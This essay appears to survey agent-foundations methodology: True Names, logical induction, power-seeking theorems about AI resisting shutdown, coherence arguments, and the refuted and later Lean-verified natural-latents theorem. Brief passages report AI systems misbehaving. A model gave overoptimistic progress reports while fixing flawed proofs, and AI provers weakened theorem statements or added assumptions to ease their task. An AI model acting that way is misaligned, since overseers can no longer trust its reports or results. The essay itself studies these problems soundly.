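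The better definition is zero mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the relationship between them. In the example, it is about 0.92 of the internal signal's 1.58 bits. If it were zero, an adversary could learn nothing about the internal signal from the radio signal, however thorough the analysis.

Researchers can't try every possible adversary, so Wentworth suggests that they instead show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Physicists trust their definition of force partly because force, so defined, is reliably related to mass and acceleration. For mathematical concepts such as probability, such relations are usually theorems.

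Commenters criticized the radio example itself. One pointed out that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. If two fair coins are tossed three times each and both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the sample shows a strong connection even though the coins are independent. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. If a measure never differs from the true value by more than some amount ε, the option that scores best on it is at most 2ε worse than the truly best option, since the measure may overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Goodhart's law causes problems when a measure is close to the true value in familiar cases but far from it elsewhere.

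Another commenter showed how the secret could still get out. Suppose the key is a random bit, the device's electricity use follows a second random bit, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. An adversary who observes only the radio signal or only the electricity use learns nothing about the key, but one who observes both can work it out exactly. Mutual information survives this objection as a definition, because the engineer's mistake was to assume that the radio signal was the only leak instead of applying the definition to everything the adversary can observe. A third participant similarly said that a True Name protects against clever uses of the outputs an engineer knows about, but not against outputs the engineer never modelled.

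There may also be no True Name. Several commenters doubted that human values have one, since people's preferences are inconsistent and depend on a lifetime of accidents. Wentworth answered that a nail's value is complicated too, yet good nails are produced by competitive markets and reputations, which both have clean mathematical descriptions. The analogy helps only if human values have some counterpart to the market. Another commenter recalled that when economists tried to define what a group wants, they mostly proved that no rule satisfies every reasonable demand. Those proofs were still progress because they showed that the everyday notion of what a group wants had to change.

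### One criterion, many consequences

Logical induction is the best example in agent foundations of a definition that passed a demanding test. It deals with uncertainty about logical facts, which standard probability theory can't handle. If A implies B, probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact can be proved, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even though no real reasoner is sure before doing the calculation.

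Philosophers and mathematicians had worried about this since at least 1950 without agreeing on what a solution would look like. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore began with a list of 17 properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner. For example, the reasoner should be right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. If two claims can't both be true, it should not give them probabilities that add up to more than 1. It should also expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

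Their definition treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 30% on a given day means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents that day. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader counts as efficiently computable if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

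A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true or false to statements that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks only a bounded loss for unbounded gains. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

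Suppose the market keeps charging 5 cents for claims of the form "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7", where the digits are too distant to calculate in time. A trader can buy one share, wait until someone has calculated the digit, and then buy another. About one share in ten pays a dollar, so a share is worth 10 cents on average and the trader makes an average of 5 cents on each. Because the trader waits for each result, it has little money at stake at any time, yet its profits grow without limit. If the price stays at 15 cents, a trader can profit by selling instead. A logical inductor must therefore come to price such claims at about 10 cents, long before anyone can calculate the digits. Once someone has calculated a digit, the price of that claim moves towards $1 or zero.

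The argument works only if there is no quick way to predict the digits. If 7s were more common at some easily recognised positions, a trader would buy only the shares for those positions and push up their price. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that, as far as they know, nobody has shown whether one can guess the *n*th digit better than chance in less than about *n* steps. The 10% figure is therefore conditional on there being no such method, as it should be, because a reasoner would want to use a pattern if there were one.

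Garrabrant and colleagues also had to show that something satisfies the definition. This is difficult because prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell, so no price is stable. To avoid this, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. The researchers combine the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and set prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing. A computer could do this, but far too slowly to be useful.

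"Logical Induction" designs its algorithm to have only two of the 17 desired properties, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it. The paper then proves that ten others follow. Because those ten weren't written into the definition, each was a test it could have failed. Other people had proposed most of them, some decades earlier and for reasons unrelated to markets, so nobody had picked them to make this definition look good. An arbitrary rule about trading would be unlikely to produce all ten. Probability theory gets part of its support the same way, since its rules follow from the demand that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone's bets.

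The ten results are not all independent tests, though. For example, one result is that a logical inductor learns to believe a sequence of provable statements before anyone has proved them. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from the result about the digits of pi by changing the frequency from 10% to 100%. The desired properties are also intuitions, and some conflict. No computable method can have all 17. Theirs gives up some, including the requirement that a reasoner become certain of a general law after seeing enough instances. They claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts.

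The main weakness is that the guarantees concern the long run, with no stated limit on how long that is. A logical inductor would still be one if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, so no finite record of a real system's beliefs can show whether it meets the definition. A logical inductor also has no way of choosing which question to work on next. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) adds that the framework ignores the internal structure of statements, such as the link between "this number has the property" and "some number has the property", and is hard to extend beyond formal logic.

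Other researchers have still built on the idea, which is better evidence for it than praise. Oesterheld and colleagues extended it from beliefs to decisions. Suppose an agent can take 0.6 for certain, or else receive the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is almost certainly impossible. If an efficiently computable strategy keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, their criterion requires the agent to keep testing it occasionally, forever. The agent may keep rejecting the strategy only if the total shortfall between the promised and actual rewards in those tests grows without limit. Facing a long series of such bets, the agent learns to take the 0.6 if it can't predict the digits. They also state that no theory could give the right odds for a single bet on an unproved conjecture. Levine suggests using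 a logical inductor to estimate, before anyone has found a proof, whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking held up mathematically, but he came to doubt their link to real systems. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues wanted to make precise an old worry that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each state has a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

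A small example shows how the argument works. An agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, into a room with three exits, each leading to a different final state. The agent stays in its final state forever, so if it cares about the long run, only the rewards of the four final states matter. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the largest reward is on the right. The optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of the assignments.

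The general theorems replace the room with a symmetry condition. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, the first action is at least as good under at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure. The paper cautions that these results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

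The three quarters in the example is a share of reward assignments, not of AI systems that might be built. Developers do not assign rewards at random. If they give the largest reward to the shutdown state, the optimal policy shuts down every time, which is consistent with the theorem. Applying the result to a real system also requires assuming that training produces a near-optimal policy. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed that assumption in 2022, showing that a similar tendency appears in many ways of making decisions, including some that are far from optimal, provided that changing the system's parameters can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. But their result still counts parameter settings, and training may be more likely to produce some settings than others.

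Turner came to criticize how people read the theorems. Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argued that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. A network trained this way need not pursue reward, just as a person whose habits formed through praise need not seek praise. On this view, theorems about policies that maximise reward tell people little about the networks that training produces. Turner later warned that suggestive terms lead readers to conclusions that the equations don't support. A commenter on Wentworth's essay had similarly observed that researchers who use Markov decision processes talk of agents, actions and rewards without asking whether these names fit anything.

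The theorems still refute the claim that an agent would need a human-like drive for power before it resisted shutdown, because in the model agents with a wide range of goals resist it. They don't show how likely a trained system is to resist, which depends on the goals that training produces. Researchers can study which goals those are in existing systems.

### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

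The second dispute concerns a more basic definition. Many theorists model an advanced AI system as an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If every capable agent had to be like this, theorists could learn a lot about future systems without knowing how anyone will build them. The usual argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility is that other agents would accept a series of trades that left them worse off, which capable agents would avoid. Supporters say this argument rests on "coherence theorems".

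Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) denies that any theorem shows this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires that given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem assumes completeness and doesn't show that agents without it lose anything.

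Suppose an agent has no preference between a trip to Rome and a trip to Kyoto, and still has none when £10 is added to either one. This is not indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the trip with the £10. No utility function fits these preferences. Kyoto would need the same utility as both Rome and Rome with £10, but those two utilities differ because the agent prefers Rome with £10 to Rome alone.

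The standard argument is that someone can exploit this agent. It holds a ticket to Rome and agrees to swap it for one to Kyoto, which it doesn't think worse. It then pays £10 to swap Kyoto for Rome, which it doesn't think worse than keeping Kyoto, and ends up with its original ticket and £10 less. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Paying £10 for Rome is worse than the free Rome ticket it gave up, so it keeps Kyoto. Its preferences are still incomplete, but these trades can no longer leave it with something worse than it could have had.

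One answer is that the agent's choices now depend on its history, so a utility function that takes the history into account could describe them. But as Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018, a utility function over whole histories can describe any behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns the highest utility to twitching exactly when the robot does. Calling an AI system an expected utility maximiser in this sense therefore doesn't help predict what it will do.

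Wentworth had come to a similar doubt by studying markets. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he recalls asking what a financial market's utility function would be, since nobody can extract free money from an ideal market. The answer from economics was that even ideal markets need not have one. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that grew out of these ideas. In it, Wentworth's side accuses the alignment field of not understanding the most basic theory of agents.

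*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gave a stronger reply to Thornley. It argued that an agent with incomplete preferences often misses gains, even if nobody exploits it. One can picture such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. The first would make Ann better off by 10 and Ben worse off by 1, and the second is the same with their roles swapped. Whichever offer arrives, the member who would lose from it vetoes it. If the members agree in advance to accept either offer, each expects to gain (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. A committee that makes every agreement of this kind ends up giving each member's interests a fixed weight, which amounts to having a single utility function.

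This reply gives some agents a reason to complete their preferences, but it needs several assumptions that Thornley's opponents had left out. The agent's preferences must divide into members whose gains can be put into numbers, and the agent must have some idea which offers are coming and be able to bind its later choices. Thornley is therefore still right on the narrower point that the cited theorems alone don't show that every capable agent maximises expected utility. The dispute also matters in practice, because Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. If capable systems tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard might disappear as they improve.

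The critic who commented on Altair's essay had earlier posted a question asking what coherence arguments prove about agents. As a test, the critic asked whether Altair had a full answer to it and whether anyone could reach one without new data. Reasoning was enough for the logical part of the question, because Thornley needed only a counterexample, but it takes experiments to find out whether trained systems keep incomplete preferences.

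### Listing the bridging assumptions

In both disputes, people disagreed less about the proofs than about bridging assumptions, the claims that a formal object corresponds to something in real AI systems. Researchers can list these assumptions before they prove anything, and readers can list them for a finished paper.

The researcher first restates the result in plain words, as in the test for drift. In Turner's theorem, "reward" becomes "the number attached to a state", and "seeks power" becomes "moves towards the larger set of final states". If the result seems much less alarming afterwards, part of the alarm came from the vocabulary. The researcher then lists what each formal object stands for in a real system, along with what the model omits, such as the device's electricity use. Finally, the researcher writes beside each assumption what would show it to be false. The table does this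 for the results above.

| Result | Bridging assumption | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Zero mutual information keeps a signal secret | The adversary sees only the outputs in the model | Another measurement that reveals the signal when combined with those outputs |
| A logical inductor's beliefs become reasonable | A real reasoner runs long enough for the guarantees to matter | A proof that the guarantees take effect too late, or poor results from a practical version in a limited field |
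| Optimal policies tend to keep options open | A trained network acts much like an optimal policy for its reward | Capable networks that regularly pass up reward they could easily get in new situations |
| The same | Training produces goals about as varied as shuffled rewards | Many different training runs that lead to the same few goals, including goals that favour shutdown |
| Agents that miss no gains maximise expected utility | Training pushes systems to complete their preferences | A capable system that keeps incomplete preferences through many trades without losing by it |

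Researchers can already investigate several of these on existing models, even though the theorems concern systems that nobody has built. A negative result on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones, but a theorist who expects a difference can say in advance what it should be and why. Some assumptions can't be checked now, such as the assumption that a superintelligent system would fit a particular definition of an agent. For these, the theorist should leave the last column empty and state the conclusion as conditional on the assumption.

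The researcher should also ask how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails. Wentworth's 2ε argument holds if the errors are small everywhere, but not if there is a large error in one unfamiliar region. So an assumption that holds in every ordinary case still needs checking in the extreme cases that a powerful optimiser would look for.

In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth adds that a proof with stated assumptions can expose problems nobody had thought of. If a device leaks despite a proof that it has zero leakage, at least one assumption must be false, and the engineers can check the stated ones in turn. If those all hold, the proof relied on an unstated one.

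## Checking that a theorem is true

A list of bridging assumptions is of little use if the theorem is false. Mathematicians find false theorems by checking each other's proofs, but in a small field few people have the training and patience to go through a new proof line by line. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell thought they had proved a theorem about "natural latents", tested it numerically and built further results on it. Two readers refuted the theorem that October.

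### What a natural latent is

The theory is about when two minds can translate between their different internal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

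They prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, are independent given the latent. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Two distant chunks of the gas are independent once the temperature is known, and a thermometer in either chunk can measure that temperature.

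Alice's latent has to be redundant because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. X₁ qualifies because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and X₂ qualifies for the same reason. If Alice's latent is to follow from whatever Bob chooses, it must follow from each of these alone. This assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation and that he and Alice agree on the observations, which are bridging assumptions when Bob is a real AI system.

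*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post in the same series, uses the example of a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Suppose the die is equally likely to be fair or loaded to show a six half the time. A fair die gives about 167 sixes in 1,000 rolls and a loaded one about 500, so either batch reveals which die it is. Someone who already knows which die it is learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The type of die is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

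Wentworth and Lorell used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the error that "very nearly" allows. The KL divergence of a distribution Q from the true distribution P is the average of log(P/Q), with each outcome weighted by its probability under P. It measures how much worse predictions from Q are than predictions from P. For example, if someone treats a fair coin as 75% likely to land heads, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits per toss. A latent's error on a condition is the KL divergence between the actual distribution and a version of it altered to meet the condition exactly.

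Now suppose each batch is a single roll. Mediation still holds exactly, and the redundancy error is only 0.08 bits, which is the information the second roll adds about the die once the first is known. But the error is small because a single roll gives so little information about the die. After one roll, an observer still lacks 0.91 of the 1 bit needed to identify it.

Wentworth and Lorell had a separate definition for each of these numbers. A *stochastic* natural latent requires only that one observation give nearly as much information about the latent as both together. A *deterministic* natural latent requires each observation to nearly determine the latent's value. The table gives the errors in bits.

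| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error | Deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of die, 1,000 rolls per batch | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Type of die, one roll per batch | 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| A constant, one roll per batch | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Deterministic latents give cleaner results about translation, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that they could ignore stochastic ones. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with an error not much larger. The deterministic latent may be a different variable from the stochastic one. In the last row of the table, it is a constant. Everyone can tell its value, and mediation fails only slightly because two single rolls are already almost independent.

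### A proof in three steps

In the summer of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which supplied a step they needed to prove the conjecture. To resample a latent, one works out the probability of each of its values from X₂ alone, then draws a new value at random with those probabilities. In the example with one roll per batch, the new label is "loaded" with probability 75% if the second roll is a six and 37.5% otherwise.

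Someone who knows X₂ can learn nothing more about the new label from X₁, because the label was drawn without using X₁. One of the two redundancy errors is therefore exactly zero. According to the theorem, if both errors were at most ε before resampling, the other error would be at most 9ε afterwards. In the die example, that error rises only from 0.082 to 0.092 bits.

The proof began by shrinking the errors, replacing the latent with one that shows its real value, say, one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This divides every error by a hundred but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Any counterexample to the theorem could therefore be turned into one with arbitrarily small errors, so it was enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.

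Next, Wentworth and Lorell replaced KL divergence with Hellinger distance, which is easier to handle. KL divergence is not a true distance, because it can change when P and Q swap places, and because the divergence from P to R can be large even when those from P to Q and from Q to R are small. To compute Hellinger distance, one takes the square root of every probability, treats the two resulting lists as points, and measures the straight-line distance between them. When two distributions are nearly the same, their KL divergence is about twice the square of their Hellinger distance.

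The rest was geometry. They connected the two distributions they had to compare by a path of three segments, each at most *d* long, so the distance between the distributions is at most 3*d*. Errors scale with the square of the distance, and (3*d*)² = 9*d*², which is where the 9 came from.

They also used a computer to search for the worst case. The largest ratio it found between the new error and the sum of the two old errors was about 4. If each old error is ε, the new error is about 8ε, just inside the bound. They discussed how one might lower the proven limit on this ratio to 4.

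### Where the proof broke

The approximation by Hellinger distance requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, and shrinking the errors doesn't ensure this. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.1*z* under P and 0.4*z* under Q. As *z* shrinks towards zero, so does the difference between the two probabilities, but the second is still four times the first.

The effect shows up in the logarithm. Let *r* be (√Q − √P)/√P, so that √Q/√P = 1 + *r*. Then

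log(1 + *r*) = *r* − *r*²/2 + *r*³/3 − …

The proof kept the terms up to *r*² and dropped the rest, which is safe if *r* is small. In this example √Q is twice √P, so *r* is 1 for every *z*. The dropped third-order term is 1/3 however small *z* is, while the second-order term is 1/2.

Wentworth and Lorell first replied that this objection was not obviously fatal, because the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which goes to zero. P does go to zero, but the terms they had kept shrink just as fast. A theorem about the ratio between errors needs the dropped terms to be small compared with the kept ones, and they aren't.

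In the example, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.20*z* (using natural logarithms), close to the true figure of 0.16*z*. But if the outcome has probability *z* under P and a millionth of *z* under Q, the approximation gives 2*z* and the true figure is 12.8*z*. As the probability under Q shrinks further, the true figure grows without limit while the approximation stays at about 2*z*, so three short legs in Hellinger distance don't bound the KL divergence.

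### How two readers found the mistake

The readers were Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who describe what happened in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They wanted practice with proofs about natural latents and had planned to try for a bounty that Wentworth and Lorell had offered for the main conjecture. Just before they began, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof and closed the bounty, so Gillen and Harwood decided to work through that proof and see whether they could improve the bound. They ran into trouble after about 20 hours.

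They found the flaw in the theorem by running a program, after they had gone through the argument carefully and were confident of every step. They only wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to prove one, but the program kept returning cases that violated the existing bound. One of them was sure that this was rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier seen similar violations, in which nearly all the probability was on one outcome, and had also dismissed them as rounding error.

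The suspicion was reasonable because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. It stores 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ as exactly 1, and the theorem fails worst at probabilities of about that size, where a real violation and a rounding error look alike. Gillen and Harwood told them apart with sympy, a program that can calculate with exact symbols or to as many digits as the user wants. The violation remained, and the resampled error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors.

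With Lorell's help, they then strengthened the counterexample until the ratio had no upper limit, so replacing 9 with a bigger number would not make the theorem true. Even the exact calculation needed checking. A bug in sympy occasionally lost precision without warning, so they switched to Mathematica.

The numerical evidence had been better than the proof, but both teams had discarded the important part of it. A researcher who sees a violation can repeat the calculation with 50 digits and then with 500. Rounding errors shrink as the number of digits grows, which distinguishes them from real counterexamples. This check takes minutes, so it makes sense to do it before spending a day looking for a bug.

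People who wanted to use the proof found the flaw. The praise for the announcement had not helped to find it. Readers had congratulated Wentworth and Lorell, and one who had doubted that the research programme was making progress was "very much excited" by the result.

### The public updates

Wentworth and Lorell responded publicly to the refutation, in numbered updates under Gillen's comment. They first checked that the counterexample was real, then conceded that the approximation fails when the probabilities are not nearly equal. Soon they were more than 80% sure that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

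According to the updates, they next conjectured that if one forces a distribution to meet two conditions in turn, the total error is at most a fixed multiple of the errors from forcing each separately. A quick numerical test supported this, but Lorell then found numerically that the most general version was false. After some back and forth with a language model, they proved a version for the two redundancy conditions, in which the total error is at most the sum of the separate errors.

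This still didn't restore the failed theorem. The new result weights each outcome by its probability in the original distribution, but the theorem required weights from the resampled distribution. An outcome can be very rare in the original distribution and fairly common after resampling, so an error that is small under the original weights may be large under the resampled ones.

The failure affected work that relied on the theorem. When Wentworth and Lorell announced the paper *Natural Latents*, they said they could now write about deterministic latents alone without losing generality. They had to add a correction because they had lost their reason for thinking so. The paper's theorem about Alice and Bob has its own proof, which does not use resampling.

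### Repairing the proof with a different measure

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after the refutation, Lorell published a repaired theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. To calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions, one averages them, takes the KL divergence from each to that average, and averages the two results. If someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two distributions and then draws a sample from it, the divergence is the amount of information the sample gives about which one they picked.

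Its square root is a true distance, so Lorell could use geometry without approximation. The route again has three legs, two of length at most √ε₁ and one of length at most √ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the original redundancy errors. The remaining redundancy error after resampling is therefore at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². Lorell proved a similar bound for mediation, which the failed theorem had not covered. More simply, each new error, whether for redundancy or mediation, is at most 5 times the sum of the three original errors.

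The coefficient 5 is not an improvement on 9, because it multiplies a sum. If both redundancy errors equal ε, the sharper formula gives (3√ε)² = 9ε, the same figure as in the failed theorem. The old geometry was sound but needed a measure for which it was valid.

Lorell reported that the repaired theorem passed numerical tests on three variables with two values each. Another reader had a language model write a search for counterexamples, which found none, but warned that they had not read the code themselves. Given the earlier error, such tests deserve little weight by themselves. The better reason to believe the theorem is that its proof is short and uses standard inequalities.

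### Whether changing the measure is drift

The repair invites suspicion because the measure of error is part of what "approximately a natural latent" means. A researcher who changes that measure whenever a proof fails can always get a theorem, but the theorems will drift toward whatever happens to be provable.

Jensen–Shannon divergence also penalizes errors less in the cases where the original theorem failed. Suppose a model puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion when the true chance is one in a thousand. The KL divergence is about 0.013 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.00035, roughly 37 times smaller. If the model treats the accident as impossible, the KL divergence becomes infinite while the Jensen–Shannon divergence hardly changes. A guarantee in terms of Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore provides little assurance about rare events whose probability a model badly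 underestimates.

Commenters under Lorell's post disagreed about which measure was appropriate. One complained that people use KL divergence whenever they want to know how different two distributions are. In this commenter's view, it measures something specific, how much one loses by using a false distribution in place of the true one, and anyone who wishes it were symmetric has chosen the wrong measure. Another replied that this is exactly the right quantity for the theory. If minds converge on certain concepts because those concepts help them predict and compress what they see, then KL divergence measures how much they lose by getting it wrong.

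Lorell's post calls the new measure "somewhat ad-hoc" compared with KL divergence, which it describes as the strong default in nearly all their earlier work, and makes finding the right measure a priority. While the old theorem was failing, Wentworth and Lorell had also written that they would need a principled reason to choose a different measure. One idea was to count only errors in predictions about observable things. Gillen doubted that any change was necessary. He had spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the main conjecture under the original measure without finding any.

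A change of measure is easier to defend if the researcher writes down what the measure has to do in the intended application before looking at which theorems it makes provable. Lorell did these in the opposite order, but said so. The change would have become drift if everyone had then forgotten the original question, but Gillen and Harwood kept working on it.

### The claim that depended on it

Wentworth and Lorell had published the main conjecture as a theorem on 22 August 2025, under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Since the proof began by resampling, the proof failed too, but this didn't show that the conjecture was false.

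By January 2026, Gillen and Harwood thought the conjecture was probably true. They compared the best deterministic latent with the best stochastic one for many distributions, and the deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. The conjecture was also true when the errors are exactly zero, and it seemed true under Jensen–Shannon divergence. They had almost proved it for two variables that each take two values equally often, but they had no promising approach to a general proof.

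One of their ideas shows how misleading small cases can be. In the two-valued case, the error of the best deterministic latent nearly matched the smallest of three standard quantities: the information X and Y share, the uncertainty left in X given Y, and the uncertainty left in Y given X. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could have a much smaller error than this. A commenter ruled out the approach in a few lines with a counterexample that works for strings of any length. In the 20-bit case, X and Y are random strings whose first 10 bits are identical and whose other bits are independent. The 10 shared bits are a natural latent with no error, yet all three quantities equal 10 bits.

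Gillen and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might prove the conjecture in the next year or two. Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof, made with the help of language models and checked by computer. It uses KL divergence, as the original conjecture did. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, and any latent, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most *C* times the given latent's total error, where *C* is the same number in every case.

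At first *C* was 1,771. Other contributors, also using AI, brought it down to 698 and later to 96, and one of them showed that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. A smaller *C* makes the theorem more useful in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a *C* of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, but that guarantee is useless for a concept that carries only one bit of information. A *C* of 2 would lower the limit to 0.02 bits.

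So the claim is true, but people learned less from the proof than they had hoped. Lorell gave no version in ordinary prose, calling the proof unfit even for "impolite human company", and said that a simpler one was still a goal. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. A year later, one of the people improving the bound said they did not think it especially important to the wider research programme, which is a question a correct proof can't settle.

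### What a proof checker does

Lorell's proof is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from what came before.

Lean would have rejected the 2025 proof at the approximation by Hellinger distance. A person can write that the higher-order terms vanish without proving it, but Lean requires a proof of how large the dropped terms can be compared with the ones that remain. Wentworth and Lorell could not have given that proof, because the dropped terms are not always small.

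Until recently, few researchers would have gone to this trouble, because translating a proof into Lean could take longer than finding it. AI has made the translation faster. In March 2026, one mathematician working with AI agents formalised a theorem about the equations of plasma physics in ten days, using 229 prompts and producing 10,445 lines of Lean. AI systems have since solved major open problems with proofs checked in Lean. Theorists who publish a key theorem without formally checking its proof should now expect readers to ask why.

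The effort is sometimes large. Lorell spent about a month on the natural latents proof. Another researcher had tried the same thing for about two weeks with a different model, which claimed to have a similar result. The researcher didn't trust the result and told the model to formalise the proof. For a week the model found and fixed dozens of flaws, and kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions, until the researcher gave up. Without Lean, the claimed result might have become another false theorem.

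Easy checking matters more because AI systems also make it easy to write long, plausible, wrong proofs. But Lean accepting a file does not settle whether the theorem is true. Jason Rute (2025), a former mathematician, warned in the Lean community's chat forum that Lean has no clear notion of correctness for proofs by cranks or AI systems, who may exploit any loophole. Rute also thought there was no clear guidance on how to use Lean to verify a contentious theorem.

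### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement. Its most important limit, which the previous section described for definitions, is that it does not verify whether the statement or its definitions represent the intended mathematics. *Lean Atlas* (2026) makes this point in introducing a tool for reviewing Lean projects.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from first-year analysis, that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. A compact set is, roughly, one that is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1. One mistake in formalizing the theorem is to leave out the requirement that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. Another is to write that for every point *y* there is a point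 *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*. This is trivially true, since *x* can be *y* itself, and it doesn't imply that a maximum exists.

Nobody can prove the false statement, so its author will get stuck and probably notice the mistake, but the trivial statement has a one-line proof that Lean will accept at once. Errors that make a theorem too weak are therefore the dangerous ones, and an AI system under pressure to finish can easily make them. One participant in the natural latents discussion had seen AI systems add assumptions to make their job easier.

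Such errors are uncommon per statement but common enough to matter. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translates whole research papers into Lean. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared its statements with the originals in 20 papers and found that 473 of 494 were faithful. The other 21 did not match the originals, although Lean had accepted them with complete proofs. These errors were spread over seven papers, so about a third of the translated papers contained at least one. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

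The same thing happened with natural latents. After Lorell's announcement, a contributor used an AI model to prove a version for any number of observed variables, looked over the statement and was happy with it. They noticed only later that the theorem covered a weaker kind of latent, which can be worked out from the remaining observations when any one is left out. They had meant the kind that can be worked out from any single observation. The proof was correct, and they soon extended it to the intended case.

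People can check a statement much faster than a proof. *Lean Atlas* separates the parts of a project that affect what the theorem means from those that only help to prove it, which a reviewer can skip. For Lorell's theorem, this meant reading one statement and a handful of definitions instead of the proof.

*AIProver* (2026), another system for translating research mathematics, has its AI model do this comparison in both directions. The model goes through the English theorem clause by clause and finds the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, assumption, quantifier and conclusion. Then it checks the Lean statement for anything absent from the English, such as an extra assumption or a fixed value where the theorem was about all values. According to its instructions, people usually skip this second check. It catches the errors that make a theorem too weak, so a human reviewer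 short of time should start with it.

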